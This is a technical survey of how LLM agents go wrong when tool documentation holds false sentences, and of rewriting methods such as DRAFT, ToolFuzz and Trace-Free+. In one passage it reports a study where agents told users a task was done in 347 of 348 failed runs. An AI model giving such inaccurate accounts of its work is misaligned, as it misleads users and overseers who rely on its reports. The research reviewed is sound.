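Xiong, Huang and colleagues found more than one kind of argument failure in over half of their failed runs, and most kinds tended to occur together with values that had drifted from the user's request. One error may have caused the others, but a hard task can also cause several mistakes separately. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a better design for this question, putting one wrong argument of a valid type into a run and comparing the result with a clean run of the same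 task. The same comparison would work for a false sentence in the documentation.

### With and without an error message

All of these mistakes except avoiding a valid argument can happen with or without an error:

| What the agent does | With an error | Without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the wrong tool | The tool rejects a cloud file's path | An empty list, which the agent reports as "no such file" |
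| Sends a wrong argument | The server rejects the date format | The server ignores an unknown field and returns everything |
| Avoids a valid argument | Doesn't arise, since no call fails | Extra work, or a report that the tool can't do it |
| Misreads the response | The program stops at a missing field | "0 credits found" |
| Passes a bad value on | The next tool rejects an empty basket ID | News from the wrong year |

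Agents recover much better from a mistake when something looks wrong. Xiong, Wang and colleagues cut successful runs short, added one mistaken step and let the model continue. After a call to the wrong tool, the larger Qwen2.5 model finished about as many tasks as before. Its completion rate fell by 0.2 percentage points after a call with an empty argument, but by 13 after a call with a wrong value. GPT-4o's rate fell by about two points in each case, so stronger models may cope better. However, the experimenters supplied these wrong values, and no description supported them.

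Whether an error appears also depends on the type of claim. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites SilentProbe, a test of production APIs in which 44 of 61 rules stated only in prose failed silently, compared with none of the 111 rules that a machine could check. Rewriters work mainly on the prose, so their false claims are likely to be about things the server gives no warning about.

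In Huang's benchmark, agents running on the weaker of two models gave 1,597 wrong answers in 2,644 sessions with the defective descriptions. Of those wrong answers, 857 (54%) were silent, meaning that the trace contained no rejected call, refusal or retry. The stronger model gave fewer wrong answers, but half of them were also silent. Huang chose many of the defects because they seemed likely to be silent, so 54% isn't an estimate for APIs in general. Still, a monitor watching for errors and retries would have missed about half of the failures in this set.

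### Searching for requests that fail

Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) built ToolFuzz, a program that looks for both kinds of failure. Its name comes from fuzzing, which means testing software by generating large numbers of inputs until something breaks. They tried it on 32 public tools from LangChain, a library for building agents, and 35 tools they wrote themselves.

ToolFuzz first calls a tool directly with generated arguments and keeps those that cause errors. A language model then reads the documentation and tries to call the tool with the same arguments. If the model refuses because the arguments break a documented rule, ToolFuzz drops them. Otherwise, the model writes a request that a user might make with those arguments, and ToolFuzz checks whether an agent given that request triggers the error. For example, a map tool rejected queries of 100 characters or more, but its description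 didn't mention this limit.

Silent failures are harder to detect because ToolFuzz has no list of right answers. It writes the same request in several ways, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA", and gives each version to the agent. It flags the requests only if the agent's arguments differ between versions, the tool's outputs differ, and the answer doesn't match a language model's prediction. The map tool returned ten results for the supermarket request and none for the grocery store request, and the agent told the user that it couldn't find any grocery stores near San Jose. In Milev and colleagues' sample code, words such as "supermarket" and "library" lead to a search of buildings, and everything else leads to a search of natural features.

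For failures that produce an error message, ToolFuzz did about as well as simply asking GPT-4o to write difficult requests, and it needed far fewer requests. It found 41 distinct errors, while GPT-4o found 38 from the documentation alone and 42 when it also had the source code. ToolFuzz did much better on silent failures, which produce no error message. It flagged 1,156 requests, and Milev and colleagues confirmed by hand that 622 were real failures, while the two GPT-4o versions found 11 and 15. However, 46% of ToolFuzz's flags were false alarms, so a person still has to check each flagged request.

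Most of the faults were omissions. For example, the tool for PubMed, a database of medical papers, had a short description that didn't explain how to search by date. When a user asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent added "2020" to the search terms and got a paper from September 2024. Once the description included PubMed's date syntax, the agent found one from November 2020.

Milev and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the documentation using the failed requests. An agent with a terminal tool passed 30.4% of a set of file-management tasks with this rewrite, up from 21.5% with the original documentation. It passed 25.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the documentation from the old text alone, but 19.7% when GPT-4o also had the source code. Accurate information about the code evidently isn't enough if the rewriter doesn't know which parts agents get wrong.

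### One false sentence, many tasks

Suppose that a task takes ten calls and that each has a 98% chance of going right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so almost one task in five fails, although each step is nearly always right. If the failures really are independent, trying again helps a lot. The chance that two attempts both fail is about 0.18², or 3%, so at least one succeeds 97% of the time.

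Now suppose that 49 of 50 tools work perfectly, and the other has a false sentence in its description that makes every call to it fail. If each task needs ten calls, each to a tool picked at random, then each call again has a 98% chance of going right and 82% of tasks succeed. But now the tasks that fail are the ones that need the faulty tool, and they fail on every attempt, so neither retrying nor taking a majority vote over several attempts helps. People who use that tool every day will see almost all their tasks fail, even though the average success rate over all users still looks respectable.

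False sentences in real documentation usually make only some of a tool's calls fail, but those calls fail the same way each time, so the results can look like confirmation. An agent that runs the first program above on ten people gets "0 credits found" ten times, which may seem more trustworthy than mixed results.

ToolFuzz can miss a clear but false sentence for the same reason. It looks for differences between several versions of a request, and such a sentence can mislead an agent in the same way every time. If all the versions produce the same call, the check on arguments passes and ToolFuzz flags nothing, however wrong the answer is. Milev and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks miss an agent that is consistently wrong, and they add the plausibility check partly for this reason. But ToolFuzz flags a request only if it fails all three checks, so the added check can only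 remove flags. ToolFuzz is therefore much better suited to finding vague or incomplete documentation than clear but false statements.

The recurrence does have one advantage. Correcting the sentence prevents all of these failures at once, which isn't true of ten unrelated slips.

### Whether agents notice the contradiction

A live API response often contains evidence that a description is false, so an agent could correct the error itself. To do so, it has to notice the conflict and then act on the response instead of the documentation.

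Agents often fail to act on information they see, even when it would help them greatly. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Every model tested saw this text in more than 90% of attempts, but none used the command in more than 6.3%.

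The help text was true, so this was not a test of false descriptions. Some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one model used 18% of the solutions it found when set to reason briefly and 46% when set to reason at length. This suggests inattention explains at least part of the result.

Coding agents can notice that documentation conflicts with the code and still follow the documentation. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which an instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this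 to training that teaches models to rank instructions above tool output, as a defense against hidden text in web pages. When they added a sentence giving existing code priority over documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code.

The same ranking could favour a false tool description over a true response, since the description comes before the task and the response comes as tool output. But the 90.1% figure probably overstates the danger. "Use print for messages" is an instruction as well as a description, and a team might want new code to follow it even if the old code doesn't. A claim about a response field only describes the API, so a model doesn't have the same reason to follow it over the actual response. Claude Code also followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store amounts of money, where the wrong convention can produce wrong results.

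Agents can also trust a tool's responses too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents adopted plausible but false answers from a search tool in 68.0% of cases, and from a code executor in 35.5%. Some models replaced a correct answer with a false one on about half of the questions they could answer without the tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents performed worse with persistently misleading responses than with none, though they partly recovered when accurate responses followed. Both papers tested false responses rather than false descriptions, but their results make it unlikely that an agent will always trust a tool's description over its responses.

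Xu and colleagues measured how agents perform when they hold a false belief about a tool and evidence to correct it is available. Six models used a tool successfully, and then the tool changed without notice. In one case, a calendar tool's `attendees` field was renamed `guests`. The tool still accepted calls with the old name but ignored the field, so it stored the event without participants. Even when the tool definition listed the new field or value, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 49% of tasks, while agents without that experience nearly always succeeded. When the documentation was complete, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

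This result shows what helps agents recover from a false belief, but not how they treat a false description, because the description here was true and the false belief came from the agent's own past. Agents that wrote the old field or value and then looked up what the service had stored corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Looking up the record seems to matter more than having it. When the service returned the stored record unasked after every write, success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a record containing the error and did nothing about it.

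An instruction to look up the result and correct any mismatch raised success from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete, and from 23% to 69% when it left out what the values meant. Agents given this instruction made more than twice as many model calls as agents whose experience was still valid. An equivalent check for the television credits would be to print the whole response whenever the count is zero, which would show the *Knight Rider* credit in one case and TMDB's error message in the other.

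The trace of a failed run will show the wrong call but often not the sentence that caused it, so someone investigating the failure may have trouble finding that sentence. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), coding agents followed an outdated test command or procedure from an instruction file in 133 runs, and mentioned the file beforehand in only two of them. They ignored an outdated file location when the task quickly led them to the right one, so the same false sentence may mislead an agent in one task but not in another.

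## When DRAFT stops rewriting, and what more rounds do

Tracing a failed task back to the sentence that caused it is hard, so it is better to catch false claims before any agent reads them. DRAFT can do this only while its loop is running. Each extra round gets a live API response that might expose a false claim, but it also rewrites the documentation and might add one, so the documentation's accuracy depends heavily on when the loop stops.

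### The stopping rule

After each round DRAFT compares the new description with the previous one. Qu and colleagues score the similarity of two successive versions as

Δ = [sim(*e*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ₋₁) + BLEU(*t*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₋₁)] / 2

Here *t*ᵢ is the description after round *i*, *e*ᵢ is now its embedding, and sim is cosine similarity. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many of the new version's words and short phrases also occur in the old version, with a penalty if the new version is shorter. Both terms equal 1 for identical texts. The loop stops when Δ exceeds 0.75, or after five rounds.

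Two descriptions of the same tool will usually have similar embeddings, so BLEU probably determines when the loop stops in most cases. If the embedding similarity is 0.95, for example, the loop stops once BLEU passes 0.55.

Δ measures how closely a description matches its previous version. Both terms in its formula compare the two texts, and neither uses the API's responses, so a false description can still get a perfect score. Qu and colleagues take a small change as a sign that the description now fits the model's understanding of the tool. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), Baidu's blueprint for an AI search system that uses DRAFT, calls a description above the threshold "sufficiently refined".

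Suppose that the description of `create_basket` says baskets expire after 24 hours, when the server really deletes them after one. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Round | Trial call | Change to the description | sim | BLEU | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a basket | Adds that the response contains `basket_id` | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.67 | Continue |
| 2 | Omits the currency | Adds the error message for a missing currency | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.80 | Stop |

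Both additions are true and useful, but the false sentence about 24 hours is still there. To disprove it, DRAFT would have to create a basket, wait more than an hour and look for it again, which a single call can't do. The sentence also helps end the loop, because its unchanged words count as overlap.

Reversing a claim's meaning also hardly affects the stopping rule. DRAFT's fifth round on the television credits tool replaced the claim that responses include a `success` flag with the claim that they don't, but BLEU between the two versions was still about 0.88, counting whole words and ignoring punctuation and capitals. The loop would have stopped there at almost any embedding similarity.

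No later call tests a claim that first appears in the last round. For the television credits tool, the last round was the third, which added three sentences based on the first successful response. BLEU was only about 0.57, but DRAFT still stops at that score if the embedding similarity is above 0.93.

Other similarity measures have the same trouble with small changes of meaning. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote separate scoring programs for 52 kinds of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but reordering the ingredients does not. General-purpose measures, including a judgement by GPT 5.4, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores. Limits and field names in a tool description are like the quantities in a recipe,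 because changing one word can make the text useless.

*ToolUniverse* (2025), a platform of tools for AI systems that do science, has an optimizer for tool descriptions that runs the real tools and analyses the accumulated results. It stops when the description reaches set scores on six quality criteria, or at a maximum number of rounds. This is a better stopping rule than waiting for the wording to stop changing, but only if the scoring catches false claims.

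### What the benchmark scores measure

Qu and colleagues tested DRAFT's descriptions with three agents, all running on models from 2024. The tasks came from the film and music halves of RestBench (TMDB and Spotify) and from the hardest part of ToolBench, where requests need several tools from different categories. The table gives the main measure, the correct-path rate, which is the percentage of tasks in which the agent's calls include the reference sequence of tools in order. The last column is for a version of DRAFT that ignores Δ and always runs all five rounds.

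| Agent | Tasks | Original descriptions | DRAFT | DRAFT, always five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TMDB | 71.00 | 88.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-4o | Spotify | 28.07 | 70.17 | 59.64 |
| GPT-4o | ToolBench | 37.00 | 51.00 | 46.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TMDB | 48.00 | 62.00 | 55.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Spotify | 24.56 | 43.85 | 38.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ToolBench | 35.00 | 47.00 | 36.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | TMDB | 72.00 | 86.00 | 79.00 |
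| Llama-3-70B | Spotify | 26.31 | 66.66 | 59.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | ToolBench | 41.00 | 53.00 | 44.00 |

The column for original descriptions shows results with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools. DRAFT's gains over these results are large, but a better search strategy can achieve some of them without rewriting. With the original Spotify descriptions, GPT-4o reached 64.91% using DFSDT, which can back out of a failing sequence of calls and try another. DRAFT scored about five points higher.

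For the second measure, win rate, a ChatGPT-based evaluator compared each attempt with ReAct's at the same task. With DRAFT's descriptions, GPT-4o won 71% of these comparisons on TMDB, 84.21% on Spotify and 78% on ToolBench. When DRAFT always ran five rounds, GPT-4o won 68%, 68.42% and 76%.

These are good results for usefulness, but the correct-path rate doesn't measure arguments or final answers, so it can't detect many of the errors that false descriptions cause. An agent that calls the television credits tool and wrongly reports "0 credits found" has still taken the correct path. The evaluator behind the win rate could detect such an error, but it only chooses the better of two attempts, and both may be wrong.

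DRAFT's descriptions also made it easier to find the right tool in a large collection. On TMDB, a ranking score for the top result rose from 24.0 to 29.0 with BM25, a keyword search method. BM25 matches words, so a false sentence with the right keywords improves the search results as much as a true one.

### Why more rounds lower the scores

Qu and colleagues plotted performance against the number of rounds and found that it generally rose at first and then declined. The table's last two columns fit this pattern, since always running five rounds lowered the correct-path rate in all nine rows, by 5 to 11 percentage points. On ToolBench, GPT-4o-mini lost almost all of its gain.

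Each difference comes from a small number of tasks. The Spotify percentages are consistent with a set of 57 tasks, so GPT-4o's drop from 70.17% to 59.64% would be six tasks. The nine rows also aren't independent, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in the main experiments and all three agents presumably read the same ones. But the drop appears with three separate sets of tools, so it is probably real.

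The cause of the decline is less clear. Qu and colleagues say only that it "may be attributed" to redundant information, which could lead to overfitting. They didn't count the false claims in each round or compare descriptions of equal length, so the decline could also come from false claims added in later rounds. In the one five-round history they print, the text grew from about 115 words to about 135 between rounds 3 and 5, and it also gained a false sentence about the flag.

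The two explanations also overlap. Overfitting normally means learning accidental features of particular examples as if they were general rules. A description that warns of timeouts because one call timed out is overfitted in this sense, and a claim generalised from one response can be false as well as superfluous.

The correct-path rate slightly favours redundancy as the explanation because it ignores arguments and answers. A false claim lowers the rate only if it leads the agent to call the wrong tools or leave out a necessary one. Long descriptions with incidental detail could easily do that, and so could a false claim about a tool's purpose. A false claim about a response field usually wouldn't, unless the agent needed that field for the next call. Somebody could settle the question by taking the round 5 descriptions, deleting only the false sentences from one copy and only the redundant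 ones from another, and rerunning the tasks with each.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that fresh evidence matters more than additional rewriting. Without the check that rejects repetitive requests, GPT-4o's correct-path rate fell from 88% to 84% on TMDB, from 70.17% to 64.91% on Spotify and from 51% to 44% on ToolBench. Qu and colleagues suggest that if the trial requests are too similar, several rounds may achieve no more than one.

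### Which description readers preferred

Qu and colleagues also had three doctoral students compare the original and rewritten descriptions for 50 sampled cases from RestBench and ToolBench. The students judged the rewrite more accurate in 30% of the RestBench comparisons and the two equally accurate in the other 70%. On ToolBench, the figures were 56% and 44%. They never judged the original more accurate, but on RestBench they preferred it for completeness in 16% of comparisons and for conciseness in 20%.

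This is reasonable evidence that the rewrites were better than the originals, especially on ToolBench, where some originals were blank or were advertisements, but it doesn't show that the rewrites were free of errors. If an original makes four claims, two of them false, and its rewrite makes twelve, one of them false, the rewrite is better, but an agent that relies on the false claim will still fail. A tie doesn't rule out errors either, because two descriptions that repeat the same false sentence can be equally accurate. The ties on RestBench (70%) could therefore include many errors that the rewriter copied.

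The students had to choose the description that "describes the tool functionality more accurately and is free from incorrect information". A comparison can show which description is more accurate, but each must be checked separately to see whether it is free from incorrect information.

The students also needed some way to recognise a false claim. Qu and colleagues don't mention giving them live API responses, and without them an invented field name looks the same as a real one. The three students agreed well on accuracy, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 on RestBench and 0.71 on ToolBench, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But all three will miss an error that isn't visible in the text, and that also counts as agreement.

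### Correcting text with and without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler version of DRAFT's problem in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

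Earlier papers had reported that the same kind of loop raised accuracy, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A loop that ends as soon as the model is right can't change a correct answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the GSM8K maths problems and GPT-3.5's rose to 89.7% on the everyday questions. When they ran the loop without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the maths problems more often than the reverse.

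Those models are now old, and later results vary. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the evidence on unaided self-correction as mixed and argues that whether it helps depends on the task. It adds that a gain from outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes. Stronger models may not solve the problem. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, because the errors that stronger models still make are deeper. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models.

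Each round of DRAFT includes a live response, and this outside feedback is an advantage over the loops that Huang and colleagues tested. But a response gives feedback only on the claims it is relevant to. In the basket example, the model gets feedback about `basket_id` and the missing currency, but it rewrites the sentence about expiry without any. DRAFT also decides when to stop without outside feedback.

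*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates two effects that an overall score combines, the errors a revision corrects and the correct answers it spoils. The same bookkeeping works for a description. Let *p* be the share of its claims that are true, *a* the chance that a round corrects a given false claim, and *b* the chance that it makes a given true claim false. One round then changes the share of true claims by

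*a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*

on average, which is positive only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.05, so that a round is six times as likely to correct a given false claim as to spoil a given true one. A description with 10 true claims out of 20 gains 3 true claims in the next round and loses 0.5. One with 18 true claims out of 20 gains only 0.6 and loses 0.9, so it gets worse.

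If *a* and *b* were constant, the share of true claims would level off rather than decline. But *a* probably falls in later rounds, because the first few calls will already have exposed the errors that single calls can expose. New errors could then produce the rise and fall that Qu and colleagues observed, even if redundancy had no effect. Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for DRAFT, so it is unknown whether new errors were the cause.

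### Errors that build up through rewriting

According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey that covers DRAFT, errors in stored tools can compound as agents reuse them. Errors can also compound in a refinement loop, since each round starts from the previous round's text.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested this with chains of up to 100 rewrites. In most chains, a model translated an English text into another language and back. One news item was originally about a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds of translation through Thai, the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. Texts also steadily lost facts when a model only rephrased them in English, despite instructions to keep the full meaning.

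When Mohamed and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, almost to zero, the texts lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. A stopping rule like DRAFT's would have ended the rewriting there, with the lost facts still missing. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may lose less.

Larger models still lose content when they edit longer documents. Laban and colleagues had models make a complicated edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files, and then undo it, so that a perfect model would restore the original. After one pair of edits, three leading models from early 2026 kept between 94% and 97% of the content. After ten pairs, they had lost about a quarter on average. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the output flagged them. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the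 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. DRAFT's losses should be smaller, because a tool description is much shorter than these documents and DRAFT rewrites it at most five times. But tool descriptions are prose, so the near-perfect results for code may not apply to them.

Rewriting also tends to make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared the certainty of original and rewritten sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models they tested raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology findings, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. In scientific text, nearly all the change came in the first round.

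Dropping "may" from a tool description can make a true claim false. If some shows have no overview, "the `overview` field may be empty" is true. Changing it to "the `overview` field is empty" makes it false for every show that has one, and an agent relying on that description wouldn't look at the field.

Better prompts reduce errors but still leave many. Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the share of paraphrased scientific sentences with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. With those instructions, the models overstated certainty about as often as they understated it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also attributes the accuracy of one earlier chain of retellings to an instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". DRAFT's printed prompt for the rewriter has no instruction to leave untested claims unchanged. Lowering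 the temperature had mixed results. It helped Mohamed and colleagues' models keep facts, but made changes in certainty more common in Belem and colleagues' experiments.

### Keeping confirmed facts fixed

A loop can avoid some of this by not rewriting everything. *DBAutoDoc* (Nagarajan and Altman, 2026) presents a program that writes descriptions for undocumented databases, where a column may have a name like `flg_b` whose meaning nobody remembers. The program describes each table using sample values, statistics and the descriptions of related tables. It then revises earlier descriptions using later ones and repeats the process.

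Users can give DBAutoDoc descriptions they have verified. The program marks these as immutable and skips them in every round, but includes them in the prompt when the model describes neighbouring tables. The model can depart from more general guidance, such as the purpose of the database.

DRAFT could do the same with individual claims, and a live response could take the place of a person for narrow ones. After its first failed call, DRAFT could have locked the sentence "This call, with no valid ID, returned `success: false`", so that no later round could conclude that the API never returns the flag. The locked sentence would have to cover only that call.

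Nagarajan and Altman haven't yet shown that fixed descriptions make the other descriptions more accurate. They report that databases with both verified descriptions and general guidance settle in two rounds, compared with three to five for databases with neither, but descriptions can settle faster without being more accurate. Their headline score of 96.1% isn't enough to show greater accuracy either, because descriptions count for 35% of it, and a description earns full credit if it isn't empty and the model's confidence in it is at least 0.5. Independent readers have not yet rated the descriptions.

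DBAutoDoc's stopping rule has much the same weakness as DRAFT's when nobody has verified the text. After at least two rounds, DBAutoDoc stops if two of three conditions hold: no description has changed materially in the last two rounds, the model's confidence scores are all high enough, or the model judges the latest changes to be cosmetic. All three conditions depend on the text or on the model's opinion of it.

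The program's work on foreign keys is more convincing. A foreign key is a column whose values point to rows in another table, so the program can check a proposed one against the data. On a sample database with 91 real foreign keys, the model and the statistics together found 90, but the published scores imply that they also proposed about 70 false ones. Fixed rules and a pruning step reduced the false ones to 10 and kept all 90 correct ones.

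Once a claim is locked, later rounds can't correct it if it is wrong or goes out of date. DBAutoDoc would also pass the error on to the descriptions of neighbouring tables. TMDB apparently added the `success` flag to its errors at some point, so a list of error fields locked before then would now be incomplete. Each locked claim would need a date and an occasional new test call.

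## Rewriting without calling the tool: EasyTool, Trace-Free+ and an MCP study

Some rewriters never call the tool, so they can't lock a claim or test it again later. They work from the old description and the schema, so they never turn a single timeout into a general warning, as DRAFT did. But they also can't discover that a sentence is false, and much of what they add is guesswork.

### EasyTool's shorter documentation

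EasyTool, an early method of this kind, mostly shortens documentation. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *EASYTOOL*, found that tool documentation was inconsistent in format, padded with material such as URLs and internal IDs, and short of usage examples. They used one prompt to have ChatGPT reduce the documentation to a sentence about the tool's purpose and a numbered list of its functions, and a second to have it write a sample scenario with parameter values, such as looking up a particular eBay product in Germany. The average ToolBench document shrank from 2,530 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 748, and the average RestBench document from 3,881 to 103. With the new text, ChatGPT's success rate on difficult ToolBench requests rose from 15.0% to 52.8%, as judged by GPT-4.

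Yuan and colleagues did call the tools in EasyTool's sample scenarios to confirm that the parameters worked, but they don't describe using the responses to correct the descriptions. The sample call printed for the television credits tool, `GET /person/456/tv_credits`, correctly has a number after `/person/`, which DRAFT's explorer didn't manage in its first two rounds. The printed text doesn't describe response fields, so it can't be wrong about a `success` flag.

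Shortening can still make a description misleading. The original documentation for the eBay tool listed the 14 places the tool covers and said that the United States was the default. The `country` parameter also had a field called `default` with the value "germany", presumably a sample value for a test form. The version that Yuan and colleagues showed their annotators keeps this field but drops the list and the sentence about the United States. An agent reading it would infer that leaving out the country returns German offers, and would have no indication that the tool doesn't cover Spain.

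Three undergraduates checked 100 of the shortened descriptions and found them all accurate. They were told to judge each one against the original document, so they would have missed any error already in that document.

### Learning from traces, then working without them

Guo and colleagues trained a rewriter, Trace-Free+, on traces from tools they had called, so that it could later rewrite the documentation of new tools without traces.

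Guo and colleagues first needed good descriptions for their model to imitate. They took 991 tools from ToolBench, had a model write 2,189 requests that each needed several of these tools in order, and ran an agent on the requests. A model then rewrote each tool's description in two steps. The first step applied general guidelines, such as stating the tool's purpose and the format of each parameter. For the second, they compared the agent's failed traces with the correct sequence of calls, turned the causes of failure into rules, and added the rules that applied to the tool. For example, a parameter named `ip_address` might gain a note that it accepts only IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.

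The result, *d*′, is the target text in two kinds of training example:

with traces: (*d*, *s*, *h*) → *d*′

without traces: (*d*, *s*) → *d*′

Here *d* is the old description, *s* the schema and *h* a summary of the traces, including errors. Training has two stages. Traces are missing from 10% of the examples in the first stage and from 90% in the second, which is close to the conditions in which the rewriter will be used. The rewriter is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about four billion parameters.

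Guo and colleagues argue that the rewriter learns which kinds of information make a description useful and then supplies them for tools it hasn't seen. The results below suggest that it does. But the examples without traces also train it to state things for which it has no evidence. Suppose failed calls showed that a server accepts "1" for some flag and rejects "true", so the target text states this rule. If the input includes the traces, the rewriter can find the evidence for this rule there. Otherwise, it has to produce the same sentence from a schema that doesn't contain the evidence, which it can only do by learning what such flags usually accept. Given a new tool, it will then present the usual rule as that tool's rule.

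The prompt adds to the problem by requiring an explanation of each parameter's constraints and of "likely validation failures". It forbids inventing other APIs, but not inventing limits. It also forbids the description from mentioning whether the rewriter received any examples, which helps explain why an agent can't tell inferred limits from observed ones.

### Results on unseen tools

The main test used 764 requests from StableToolBench, where some responses are simulated, and the film and music tasks from RestBench. None of the tools had appeared in training. At each step, the agent, GPT-4.1, chose a tool and filled in the arguments. The step succeeded if GPT-4.1 chose the right tool and the call went through. Whether or not the step succeeded, the test program continued with the right tool, so that one mistake didn't make later steps fail. A request succeeded only if all its steps did.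 The table gives the percentage of successful requests.

| Tasks | Original descriptions | Guidelines only | Trained without traces | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.1 | 44.6 |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| TMDB | 49.5 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 49.3 |

Trace-Free+ beat the original descriptions in every row of the results, including by 25 percentage points on TMDB. EasyTool's descriptions did worse than the originals on StableToolBench, which Guo and colleagues attribute to prompts designed for older models. On single-step requests, general guidelines worked slightly better than the trained rewriter. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their training requests, which needed three tools on average.

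The benefit of learning from traces is less consistent than the overall gains. The third column shows the same small model trained only on examples without traces. On the multi-step StableToolBench requests, this model came within half a point of Trace-Free+, so nearly all of the improvement there came from imitating good descriptions. But on TMDB, training with traces added 17 points. The multi-step average gives equal weight to three sets of requests, and the original descriptions got by far their lowest score, 17.6%, on the smallest set, which has 61 requests.

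Better descriptions helped more when the agent had more tools to choose from. Guo and colleagues added up to 150 other tools to each multi-step request and did not correct the agent's choices. Averaged over these tests, Trace-Free+ raised the success rate by about 61% relative to the original descriptions. Statements about when not to use a tool probably matter most when there are many tools. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, which checks the form of a call against a reference without running it, three models gained between 0.3 and 2.4 points.

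These tests detect false limits that are too loose much better than ones that are too strict. If a description gives a looser limit than the real one, an agent may send a value that the server rejects, and the step fails. A limit that is too strict may lead the agent to make extra calls or miss a valid option, but it doesn't make a call fail. A rewriter that invents strict limits can therefore score well on this measure.

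The StableToolBench schemas were also better than those a new tool would normally have, because Guo and colleagues had already called the tools and corrected the schemas. The comparison was still fair, since all the methods used the corrected schemas. But even a rewriter that made no calls itself benefited from these earlier calls.

### The Walk Score limits against Walk Score's own reference

Guo and colleagues present the limits that Trace-Free+ gave for the Walk Score tool as inferences from the schema. Walk Score publishes an API reference, so we can check each limit against it.

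| Rewritten description | Walk Score's reference | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| `lat` is between −90 and 90, `lon` between −180 and 180 | No ranges, but an error code for invalid coordinates | Almost certainly right |
| `address` must not be URL-encoded | "The URL encoded address" | Wrong for direct calls, perhaps right for the hosted tool |
| `bike` and `transit` must be exactly "1", not "true" or "on" | Set each to 1 to request the score | "1" is right, the exclusions are unconfirmed |
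| `format` must be "json" or empty, with XML as the default | XML or JSON, with XML as the default | Right that both work |
| Any other `format` is rejected | XML is one of the two formats, and no error code covers a bad format | Doubtful |
| Not for live traffic or historical trends | Returns walking, transit and cycling scores | Right |

The comparison is limited because ToolBench's tools come from RapidAPI, a marketplace that hosts APIs, and the hosted version of an API may not behave exactly like the one in the reference. For instance, it may check or change values before passing them on.

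The difference matters most for the address. URL encoding replaces characters that aren't allowed in a URL, so a space becomes `%20`. The old description called for an encoded address, in the same words as the reference, and Trace-Free+ reversed that instruction. The old description was right for a program that builds the URL itself, and Walk Score's own sample script encodes the address before adding it to the URL. But an agent only fills in an argument, and software between the agent and the server may do the encoding. A Python client, documented in *Source code for walkscore.api*, puts the plain address in a list of parameters and presumably leaves the encoding to a standard library. If the hosted tool works the same way, an address that the agent has already encoded will be encoded twice, and a space will arrive as `%2520`.

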